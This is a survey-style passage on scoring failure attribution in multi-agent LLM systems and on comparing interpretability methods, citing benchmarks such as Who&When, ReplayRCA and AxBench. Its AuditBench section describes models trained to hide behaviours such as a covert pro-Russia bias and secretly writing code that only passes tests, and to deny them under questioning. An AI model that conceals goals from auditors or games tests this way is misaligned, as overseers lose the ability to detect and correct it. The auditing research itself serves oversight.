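Agents now often work in teams, where one plans, another searches the web and a third writes code. When a team fails, explaining its last output rarely explains the failure. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that had to count the films that appeared on two top-ten lists. At step 12, an agent called WebSurfer retrieved a table of rankings. At step 16, another agent, Assistant, compared the lists and missed *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth on one of them. At step 19, the team answered five instead of six.

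An attribution for the output at step 19 would probably highlight the "five" in an earlier message. That would be faithful, because the team did repeat the number, but the mistake happened three steps earlier. In a run of fifty steps, a researcher could explain all fifty outputs this way and still not know which step ruined the result. The researcher also can't rely on an error message to find it, because an agent can fail silently and the effects of an early bad decision may show only many steps later (*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, 2026).

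Failure attribution is the task of identifying which agent made a mistake (modularity), at which step (temporal resolution), and whether changing that step would have changed the outcome (causality). Researchers can score an explanation on each of these three criteria.

### The Who&When benchmark

The standard test, Who&When, comes from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) and is built from 184 failed runs of 127 systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, and their runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and have up to 130 steps.

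The correct answer for each run is its "decisive error":

t* = the earliest step t for which Z(run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0

Z is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. The definition is causal, but the labels come from three experts who read the logs and judged which correction would have made each run succeed. This took them 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, which they settled by discussion.

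Agent-level accuracy is the share of runs in which a method names the right agent, and step-level accuracy is the share in which it names the exact step. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o read the logs in three ways. It saw the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half that contained the mistake. These are the results in percent when GPT-4o also knew the correct answer to the task:

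| Method | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| All at once | 54.3 | 12.5 | 55.2 | 5.3 |
| Step by step | 35.2 | 25.5 | 34.5 | 7.0 |
| Halving | 44.1 | 24.0 | 51.7 | 6.9 |

Reading everything at once was the best way to find the agent, but in short runs it was worse than guessing at finding the step. Averaged over all conditions, the best method for each question got 53.5% of agents and 14.2% of steps right.

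Scores have risen a lot since then. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Terra, with no special method, found the exact step in 52% of short runs and 36% of long ones. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 39% on long runs, but the percentages fit a test set of only 28 such runs, so its lead would be one run. DeFA, a method from Deng and colleagues, maps which earlier results each step uses, then asks a model to pick the decisive error. With GLM-5.2 as the model, it found the step in 52.7% of all 184 runs and the agent in 72.3%. The best older method with the same model found the step in 43.5%.

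Zheng and colleagues also argue that models recognise more than they report. When they asked Qwen 7B, a small model, to go through the short runs step by step, it named the right step in 13% of them. A decoder trained on its activations did so in 48%. But only the decoder learned from labelled runs, so some of the gap may come from it learning which kinds of step tend to get the label.

### Complete records

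Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not everything it read. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this makes at least 21% of the cases impossible to attribute reliably. The paper's benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs from three systems. It includes the full input to every step, the tool results and the system's settings, and it lets researchers rerun the systems.

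With all this information, a GPT-4o agent that could look up individual steps named the right agent in 66% of runs and the right step in 30%. Without the inputs and settings, it named the right agent in 54% and the right step in 17%. Early mistakes were the hardest to find. In Magentic-One's runs, step-level accuracy was 8% when the mistake was in the first third of the run and 52% when it was in the last third.

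Rerunning the system raised step-level accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%, which means the right step was identified in about seven more runs. For up to three suspected steps, the procedure changes the input so that the agent should avoid the suspected mistake, then checks the next three steps. It therefore tests whether the agent's behaviour improves over those steps, not whether the run would have succeeded.

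### Near misses

Both benchmarks define a more lenient score, which accepts a prediction if

|predicted step − labelled step| ≤ δ

In the film example, the labelled step is 16. A method that names step 14 is wrong under the strict score (δ = 0) and right with δ = 2. A developer who starts reading at step 14 will soon reach the mistake, so some leniency makes sense. But if WebSurfer took step 14, the lenient score accepts an answer that blames the wrong agent.

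The lenient score is more forgiving for shorter runs. With δ = 3, up to seven steps count as correct, so a random guess has at most a 14% chance of being correct in a run of 50 steps, but up to 70% in a run of ten. Zhang and colleagues therefore applied the lenient score only to the long runs. On those runs, δ = 5 raised the all-at-once method's score from 4% to 43% and the step-by-step method's from 8% to 34%, which reversed their order. The main results for TraceElephant use the strict score.

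Deng and colleagues applied the lenient score to short and long runs together. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeFA scored 48.9% on exact steps, compared with 14.7% for the all-at-once method. With δ = 3, however, DeFA scored 69.0% and the all-at-once method scored 72.8%. A lenient score is hard to interpret unless the strict score and the rate for random guesses appear beside it.

### High scores without reading the run

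A method can also score well because the labels follow a pattern. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied customer-service agents on the τ-bench benchmark. On three of the paper's sets of failures, a rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time.

Most of these agents had simply given up, so no single action had put the goal out of reach. By convention, the label then goes to the point where the agent gave up, which is usually at the end. When Naagarajan and Streif checked 596 failures by replay, only 66 (11%) contained an action after which the task could no longer succeed. They propose reporting

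lift = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best rule that uses only position

On one set, a method based on the agent's activations scored 0.53 and the last-step rule scored 0.88, so the lift was −0.35. Guessing by position works much less well on Who&When, where the best position rules score 0.16 on short runs and 0.12 on long ones. The recent results are therefore well above what position alone can achieve. In Zhang and colleagues' original tests on long runs, GPT-4o scored at most 0.088 with the three basic methods, and the best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 0.138, barely above the best position rule.

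Researchers can avoid relying on human judgment by creating the failures themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes one such dataset, Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When with 12,326 failed runs. Its developers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. DeFA found the exact step of the error in 80.3% of a sample of 300 text runs.

However, inserting an error can leave traces. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found that in one of the benchmark's systems, the agent's written reasoning stops right after the inserted error. The last step with reasoning was the one with the error in 310 of 311 runs. Models fine-tuned on these labels scored almost 100%, but lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps. Models without this training lost at most 9 points.

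Results on inserted errors may also not carry over to natural ones. On the AFTraj benchmark, a simple classifier that reads one turn at a time scored 66% on inserted errors, compared with 48% for GPT-4.1. On errors that agents had made on their own, the classifier scored 20% and GPT-4.1 scored 55%. Both scored 50.3% overall because about two thirds of the failures were inserted.

### How a replay test works

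A replay test runs the system again instead of comparing an answer with a label:

1. Restore the run to the moment before step t, including the agent's history and any files or databases it has changed.
2. Replace the action at step t, or let the agent choose again.
3. Let the agent continue to the end. Repeat this several times, because its choices are partly random.
4. Do the same from the same point with the original action.
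5. Compare the success rates.

Suppose four of five runs succeed with the new action and one of five succeeds with the original. The effect of the change is 80 − 20 = 60 percentage points. Without step 4, the researcher would credit the change with all 80 percentage points.

### Three versions of the test

Replay scores are still proposals, and researchers build them in different ways.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) lets the agent choose again at one step and measures how the failure rate changes. This also reruns every later step, so a step before the mistake can appear to have caused it. Suppose an agent looks up an order at step 1, wrongly decides on a refund at step 2 and pays it at step 3. When the agent chooses again at step 2, it makes the wrong decision 40% of the time. Rerunning from step 2 gives a failure rate of 40%, but so does rerunning from step 1, because the agent then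 reaches step 2 again. Rerunning from step 3 gives 100%. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which choosing again has a clear effect, which here is step 2.

The method found the planted cause in a small artificial model, but Shah didn't test its accuracy on real agents. It also misses mistakes that an agent makes every time, because letting the agent choose again changes nothing. Shah's software can force a different action instead, but someone has to know which action to try.

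*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) has a language model propose three small edits to each step of a failed run. A step's Causal Responsibility Score is 1 if at least one edit turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%) on four benchmarks. But it reran the later steps only for programming tasks, which account for 201 of the repairs. For the other 354, a model predicted whether the edited run would succeed. The programming figures also contain an error, since the 523 successes and 488 failures listed add up to more than the 947 problems.

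Taking the best of three attempts without a control makes a chance success more likely. If a rerun has a 20% chance of succeeding regardless of the edit, the probability that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses replay to grade other models' diagnoses of agents that handle refunds, recalls and stock in a simulated office. In the post-hoc track, a model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The original agent then continues from that step five times with the replacement and, as a control, five times with its own action. The score, called causal repair, is the difference between the two success rates.

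The study tested 13 models on 62 failures, which averaged 66 steps each. Grok 4.7 scored highest, at +51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63), and the lowest score was +32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The control mattered because repeating the original action at a random step led to success 27.7% of the time.

| Study | What changes at the step | Control | Tested on | Result |
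|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah | The agent chooses again | The observed run | Small artificial models | Found the planted causes |
| Bonagiri and colleagues | A model tries three edits | None | 1,299 failures, mostly with predicted outcomes | 42.7% repaired |
| Canale and Soulis | The model under test proposes one action | The original action, replayed | 62 failures in a simulated office | +51.3 points for the best model |

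The last two results are not comparable, because one is a share of failures without a control and the other is an improvement over a control.

### Which step is the right answer?

Canale and Soulis imagine an agent that fails to read the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Suppose also that a second agent has the job of checking the amount, and approves it at step 22. The definitions above then give different answers:

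| Definition | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who&When: the earliest mistake whose correction would save the run | Step 5 |
| TraceElephant: the point where the agent responsible for catching the mistake misses it | Step 22 |
| Causal Agent Replay: the latest step at which choosing again still helps | Step 40, if the agent sometimes corrects the amount there |
| ReplayRCA: any step at which one new action saves the run | Step 5, 22 or 40 |

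An explanation that names step 5 would be right by Who&When's definition and wrong by TraceElephant's. When Naagarajan and Streif told a language model that, for agents that give up, the label goes to the point of giving up, its accuracy on one set of failures rose from 0.41 to 0.85, because most of its errors had come from using a different definition of "decisive".

Real replays confirm that a run can have several good repair points. In one of Canale and Soulis's runs, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email at step 43. Replacing the email raised the number of successes from one in five to all five. Making the agent read an order at step 34 raised it from zero to three. A benchmark that labels only one step per run as correct would mark one of these diagnoses as wrong.

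As a stand-in for a label, Canale and Soulis also scored each model by how often it chose the same step as most of the others. GPT-6 Astra came first on that score but eighth on causal repair. This is weak evidence, because the differences in repair between models could be due to chance. The last-step rule gives clearer evidence, since GPT-6.1 Sol's causal repair fell from +45.2 to +28.1 when it had to act at the last step. The rule does very well against some labels but poorly in replay.

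A successful repair doesn't prove that the original step was a mistake. If an agent skipped the policy at step 5, having it read the policy at step 30 might save the run, even if its original action there was harmless. Replay is the better standard for an operator who wants to rescue a run, but a developer who wants to prevent the next failure needs to know where the mistake began, which replay alone doesn't show. Canale and Soulis suggest combining labels and replays on the same runs, which would let researchers score explanations for both purposes.

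### Replays that differ by chance

Replay works only if the restored run is the same as the original. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) tested this with a scripted agent whose tools sometimes failed at random. They saved 24 states, restored each several times and compared the results with the original run. The restored copies always matched each other, but they differed from the original in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

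The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when tools failed. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that position too, all 24 matched. The final grade was the same in every case, so a researcher who compared only outcomes would have missed the problem. Nobody has measured whether such differences change what a real model does. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that none of the earlier replay methods they examined, including Causal Agent Replay and CausalFlow, gives a measured rate of agreement with the original run. ReplayRCA uses an environment without randomness and checks that every earlier observation is identical before it changes anything.

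The agent's own choices still vary. In the run with the incomplete email, repeating the original action led to success in three of five reruns from step 42 and one of five from step 43. This difference could easily be chance. If the true success rate is 40% at both steps, five reruns produce three or more successes 32% of the time and one or none 34% of the time. Identifying the step where a failure occurred therefore takes many more than five reruns per step.

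### Steps that cause a failure together

Some failures need two mistakes, such as a wrong amount and a checker who misses it. Shah built an artificial three-step model in which the run fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The published figures imply that each of these steps goes wrong 30% of the time when rerun. Rerunning only one lowers the failure rate from 100% to 30%, so each seems responsible for 70 percentage points. These add up to 140 points, but rerunning both lowers the failure rate by only 91 points, to 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%.

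Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the 91 points without counting anything twice. Let v(S) be the failure rate when the steps in S stay as they were and the agent chooses again at all the others. A step's Shapley value is its average effect on v when steps are added to S one at a time, over every possible order:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(steps before i, plus i) − v(steps before i)]

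Adding the first mistake before the second raises v from 0.09 to 0.30, an effect of 0.21. Adding it after the second raises v from 0.30 to 1, an effect of 0.70. The average effect is 0.455, and it is the same for the second mistake. Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two mistakes, and about 0 for the step that played no part.

In the opposite case, either of two mistakes is enough to ruin a run, so correcting only one doesn't help, just as ablating one of two redundant pathways in a network doesn't change its output. This may be why 5 of the 62 failures in ReplayRCA, where each diagnosis can change only one action, were not repaired by any model. Shapley values give both mistakes some of the blame, but researchers have to estimate them from a small sample of orders, because a run of 50 steps has about 10¹⁵ possible sets S and each v(S) takes several reruns.

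## Comparing local and system-level methods

A researcher could use a saliency map of the emails, a circuit, an SAE or a diagnosis of the agent's log to find out why the train-booking agent chose Tuesday, but no existing scale can rank all four methods.

### Obstacles to a single ranking

The methods explain different things. A saliency map explains one output, while a circuit explains how the model performs a task on many inputs. An SAE describes activations on any text, and a log diagnosis explains the outcome of a whole run. A saliency map of an agent's last message and a diagnosis of its whole run can therefore identify different causes and both be correct.

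The methods also use different units. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers judge SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations and how few features they need, and circuits by how much of the model's behaviour they recover (faithfulness). They judge steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its output, by how much the output changes. All three can steer a model, but nobody can say whether a reconstruction error of 0.1 is better than a faithfulness of 0.8.

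The methods also differ in how much compute they need. A gradient-based saliency map takes about one forward and one backward pass through the model. Replaying the booking agent once from each of its nine steps takes 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 45 agent steps. Replaying it ten times from each step, five with a new action and five with the original one, takes 450. An SAE takes a lot of compute to train but little to use afterwards, so the compute per explanation depends on how many explanations the researcher needs.

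### Conditions for a fair comparison

Researchers can compare methods more fairly by using the same behaviour, intervention budget, explanation size and held-out cases for every method.

The behaviour has to be specific, such as "the agent booked Tuesday although the user preferred Thursday". The budget matters because a slow method may look bad only for having been tested on few examples. This may have happened to exact patching in the MIB benchmark. Computing time is a better measure of the budget than the number of interventions, since replaying an agent once can take far more computation than one ablation on a short prompt.

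Researchers can match two circuits in size by giving each the same share of the network's connections, but they have no agreed way to compare the size of ten words of an email with that of ten SAE features. A rough substitute is to give readers the same amount of time with each explanation.

Held-out cases can give different methods a common task. The researcher sets aside some changes that no method has seen, such as deleting an email line or replacing the action at step 4. People then use each explanation to predict whether the agent will still book Tuesday. Barez and colleagues propose this score:

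explanation utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

Suppose people are right 55% of the time without help, 70% with the saliency map and 80% with the log diagnosis. The map then scores 15 percentage points and the diagnosis 25. But the ranking depends partly on which held-out changes are chosen. The map has an advantage if most of them delete lines from emails, and the diagnosis does if most of them replace actions, so it is better to report the result for each kind of change.

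### Static attribution beside agent logs

In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) compare input attribution with the diagnosis of agent runs. To test attribution, they trained two classifiers to recognise advertisements for IT jobs and measured how similar an attribution method's word rankings remained after small changes to the input. The average rank correlation was 0.86 for a simple model that uses word frequencies and 0.61 for a small neural network. This correlation measures stability rather than faithfulness, so a method that gave every input the same ranking would get the maximum score of 1.

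The agent half of the study used 50 runs of an airline customer-service agent and 33 runs of an agent that looks things up on the web. A language model was given each log without the outcome and flagged six kinds of fault. One of these, losing track of the state of a booking, was 2.7 times as common in failed airline runs as in successful ones. Airline runs with this fault succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for those without it.

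The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. The percentages imply that the judge flagged the fault in 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones. A gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, which is above the 0.8% significance threshold given by the usual correction for testing six faults. The paper's summary of the airline runs also gives different totals, 22 failures and 28 successes. The paper reports the web agent's success rate as 17.39%, but two successes in 33 tasks is about 6%.

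The web agent succeeded only twice, so its results provide little evidence. Chaduvula and colleagues treat choosing the wrong tool as decisive for this agent because the judge flagged it in 48% of failures and in neither success. Even if the fault were unrelated to the outcome, it would be absent from both successes more than a quarter of the time.

The two halves of the comparison use different tasks, models and scores, so their results can't be compared directly. In one experiment, however, Chaduvula and colleagues applied both approaches to the same data. They trained a small classifier to predict success from the six flags, then applied SHAP to it. The SHAP results explain the classifier rather than the agent, and they depend on the judge's flags being right.

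They conclude that attribution can't reliably diagnose failures in agent runs. This may be true, but they didn't test whether an attribution method could find known mistakes, or check the judge's diagnoses by replay. They acknowledge that their evidence is mainly correlational, so it doesn't justify their statement that losing track of the state "reduces" the chance of success. A fairer test would apply both methods to the same failed runs and check the step each identifies as the mistake against labels or replays.

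### ATLIS and what logs leave out

In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues argue that interpretability has to deal with whole systems of agents. They want researchers to develop it alongside agents' new abilities instead of adding it after something goes wrong. They also want different methods for different sources of opacity, and want operators to use them throughout deployment instead of in a single audit.

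Zhu and colleagues' framework, ATLIS, has five layers of interpretability, which operators apply at five stages of deployment. Lightweight monitoring runs all the time, and an incident triggers deeper analysis. Their example is a system whose referrals to palliative care start to diverge. The first layer detects the change in behaviour. The next three trace it to how the system weighs its memories and how its components hand over work. The last layer checks the safety limits and brings in a clinician. Zhu and colleagues say methods for explaining single outputs would miss the problem, because it develops through many interactions.

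This is a good argument for looking at whole runs, but ATLIS is a plan for where to use explanation methods and doesn't measure whether the explanations those methods produce are right. Zhu and colleagues themselves call for shared benchmarks of agent failures.

Another objection to system-level methods is that they often rely on logs, and even a complete log leaves out the model's internal computation. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) compares logs to the outward signs from which an agent guesses a user's state of mind. Logs and outward signs both make behaviour easier to trace without giving direct access to what produced it. Full logs are also often too long for people to read, so *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) presents a method that reconstructs which actions and observations led to an outcome.

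Aghzal, Geva and colleagues studied a failure of this kind in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026). Their web agent ran on a language model with 7 billion parameters and received a list of the actions available on each page, but 32.6% of the 2,071 actions it chose weren't on the list. For example, while looking for a 2022 Tesla on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that didn't exist. The log records this mistake but not its cause.

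A decoder could partly predict these invented actions from the model's activations before the agent had written anything. Given one invented action and one valid one, it ranked the invented one as more suspect 80% of the time. Aghzal and colleagues then tried two ways of correcting the behaviour:

| Intervention | Invented actions corrected | Valid actions spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting activations along the decoder's direction | 85% | 7% |
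| Best change to particular attention heads and feed-forward blocks | 8.9% | 2.4% |

This comparison is much fairer than the previous one because it uses the same model and behaviour. It still doesn't show that the direction is a full explanation. A small change in how the prompt listed the actions removed much of the steering effect, so the direction may have depended on the prompt's format.

Aghzal and colleagues also found that activation patching is hard to use across an agent's steps. Patching needs two runs that differ in one known respect, but every action changes the page and lengthens the history. They tried to make matched pairs by deleting from the list the valid action that the agent had chosen. The agent then invented an action in only 38% of cases, and after one step the two runs were no longer comparable.

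Researchers can use a log to narrow the search to a few steps, then use internal methods to examine the model at those steps. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes decoders that use SAE features to predict, before an agent acts, whether it needs a tool and how risky the call would be. No one has yet tested whether changing those features would change the agent's tool calls.

### Two general frameworks

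Two frameworks from 2026 offer standards that apply to many kinds of method. Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions:

- attribution faithfulness, or how well a method's importance scores match the effects of interventions
- completeness, or how much of the behaviour the explanation accounts for
- stability, or how little the findings change with random seeds, settings and wording
- causal validity, which consists of the scores for necessity, sufficiency and specificity
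- human interpretability, or how much the explanation helps people predict and repair the model

Each dimension has formulas. For example, sensitivity to settings is the highest score minus the lowest, divided by the average. A circuit-finding method that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 under three settings has a sensitivity of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Barez and colleagues ask researchers to report all five dimensions, including the unfavourable ones, and to compare methods with baselines such as random directions. They admit that a full evaluation requires substantial resources and that any pass mark would be somewhat arbitrary.

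The framework covers causality thoroughly. Its only score for modularity is specificity, which tests one set of components at a time and so can't establish a double dissociation. It covers time only through "checkpoint consistency", one of its measures of stability. This measure could even penalise a method for correctly detecting when a mechanism forms, because finding the mechanism in a later checkpoint but not an earlier one is an inconsistent result.

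In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead ask whether interpretability claims meet three scientific standards. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could prove it wrong, reproducible if it holds across repeated runs and on unfamiliar inputs, and predictive if researchers can use it to predict what the model will do in new conditions.

They give the example of a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and chooses the masculine form. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, a neuron that activates for these sentences could stand for "doctor" or for "male". If it stands for "doctor", the model is choosing a gender based on a profession, which is a bias. Only sentences that separate the two, such as one about a male teacher, can show which one the neuron stands for.

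Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | maybe | no | maybe |
| Networks built around concepts named by experts | yes | maybe | no |
| Attention maps | no | no | no |
| Decoders | maybe | yes | maybe |

No family of methods meets all three standards. But the ratings are judgements not based on scores or thresholds, so another group could reasonably rate the same methods differently.

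This framework covers causality through falsifiability, since a causal claim should predict the effect of an intervention. Lee and colleagues complain that many features affect several behaviours at once, which is a modularity problem, but don't propose a score for it. Their prediction standard concerns new inputs and doesn't require a method to identify when something happens. Barez and colleagues' framework is easier to apply because it has formulas.

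### Usefulness as a rival criterion

Some researchers prefer to judge a method by what it lets people do. Aghzal and colleagues, for example, count an explanation as better if it helps improve the model's performance. This test doesn't require knowing the correct explanation in advance, and it can be applied to any method.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested many methods on two such uses, concept detection and steering, with two Gemma-2 models. Each set of tests had 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. For detection, a method had to tell texts that contained a concept from texts that didn't. Its score is the chance that it ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a method had to make the model work the concept into its answers. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how relevant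 it was to the request and how fluent it was. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them gets 0 overall.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns to detect and steer together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
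| SAE features chosen by their existing labels | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE features chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Decoder | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.426 | not tested |

The ranking depends heavily on whether the methods are used for detection or steering. The decoder is almost the best at detection but the worst of these methods at steering. Choosing SAE features with labelled examples made detection much better and steering slightly worse. Integrated Gradients did worse than guessing, but it is designed to show which parts of an input affected an output, which this test does not measure.

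Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated SAEs because the features had poor labels. They relabelled the features by matching them with tags that users had put on forum posts. With labels from several of the forums, features steered about as well as the LoRA baseline, though not as well as prompting. Part of the gain probably comes from easier concepts, since prompting also scored higher with the new labels. They also kept only the 50 best feature-label matches for each forum and tuned the strength for every feature separately, so the result shows that some SAE features steer well but not that a typical one does.

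Prompting is the best way to steer the model in both studies, but it reveals nothing about how the model works, so an explanation can't be judged only by how useful it is for steering.

### Finding hidden behaviours

Auditing is closer to what many people want from interpretability. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess to it. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in discussions of policy. An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, usually with one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. The agent made 16 attempts with each combination of model and tool.

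The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% of the time with the best tool. That tool used another model to write many varied text openings, which the target model then continued. It doesn't need access to the target's activations.

Tools that read or change activations helped only with some targets. Sheshadri and colleagues had implanted the behaviours with either documents that described them or conversations that demonstrated them. The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models trained on documents, but hardly changed it for those trained on conversations. When the targets had stronger training against confessing, the agent's success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 points lower with these tools than with chat alone. SAEs helped little on average for any type of target.

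Some individual results were clear successes that the averages do not show. In the document-trained models with weaker training against confessing, chat alone revealed opposition to AI regulation in one of 16 attempts, and adding SAE features raised this to eight. However, two tools that work without activations each reached 15.

A low score can also result from the investigator agent using a tool poorly. In two thirds of the attempts where the agent had a plain text-completion tool, it never used it. In another case, a model secretly wrote code that only passed the tests. The SAE pointed to features about the format of programming problems, and the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap" and expect that it may narrow as agents become more capable. The benchmark therefore scores the tool and the agent together,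 and a better agent could change the ranking.

The main objection to judging methods by their usefulness is that success on one task may not carry over to another. AuditBench supports this, since the same tools helped with some targets and did harm with others. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which kind of training will produce models most like a future model that conceals something. False explanations can also score well on usefulness, as with Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical tool that highlights random words or punctuation. Usefulness should be scored separately, but it can't replace a test of whether the explanation is true.

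### What researchers have measured

The table shows which criteria researchers have tested for each family of methods. "Measured" means that researchers have used a direct test, whether or not the methods did well on it.

| Family of methods | Causality | Modularity | Temporal resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps and other input attributions | Measured, with deletion, insertion and retraining | Not measured, as they don't divide the network | Partly, with planted signals in artificial time series |
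| Circuits | Measured, with faithfulness in MIB | Partly, with specificity and other tasks' circuits | Indirectly, with the faithfulness of circuits that track position |
| SAE features | Measured, with swaps in MIB and steering in AxBench | Measured, with several tests in SAEBench | Indirectly, with smoothness and joined texts |
| Divisions of a network into parts | Measured, by ablating the parts | Measured, but the scores disagree | Not measured |
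| Features followed through training | Partly, with ablation at some checkpoints | Not measured | Partly, limited by gaps between checkpoints |
| Diagnoses of agent logs | Measured, but replay scores are still proposals | Partly, by naming the right agent in Who&When | Partly, by naming the right step in Who&When |

No family has direct tests on all three criteria. Timing has the largest gaps.

### How weights can reverse a ranking

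Methods can be compared on each of the three criteria separately instead of by one combined number. Suppose two methods explain why the booking agent chose Tuesday, using the same 100 held-out runs and the same computing budget. Each method identifies a step and proposes a change at that step. The researcher records how often the change makes the agent book Thursday, how often it leaves the choice of fare unchanged, and how often the identified step is the right one.

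| Score | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Causality: the day changes | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Modularity: the fare stays the same | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Timing: the step is right | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Total with equal weights | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Total with weights of 60%, 20% and 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 |

B ranks higher when all three criteria have equal weight. If causality gets more weight and the other two criteria share the rest equally, A overtakes B when causality reaches about 54% of the total. The data don't determine whether causality should get 50% or 60%.

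A more lenient timing rule can have the same effect. If accepting steps that are off by one raises A's timing score to 0.90 and leaves B's at 0.70, A scores higher overall with equal weights, 0.70 to 0.67.

Separate scores avoid this problem and let people apply their own requirements. An operator may need a change that corrects the day and leaves the fare alone. A does both in at most 30 of the 100 runs, because it leaves the fare alone in only 30. B does both in at least 30, because it fails to correct the day in 40 runs and disturbs the fare in 30. B is therefore at least as good as A for this operator, regardless of how the scores are weighted. The researcher can also count the runs that meet both requirements, a number that a weighted total doesn't show.
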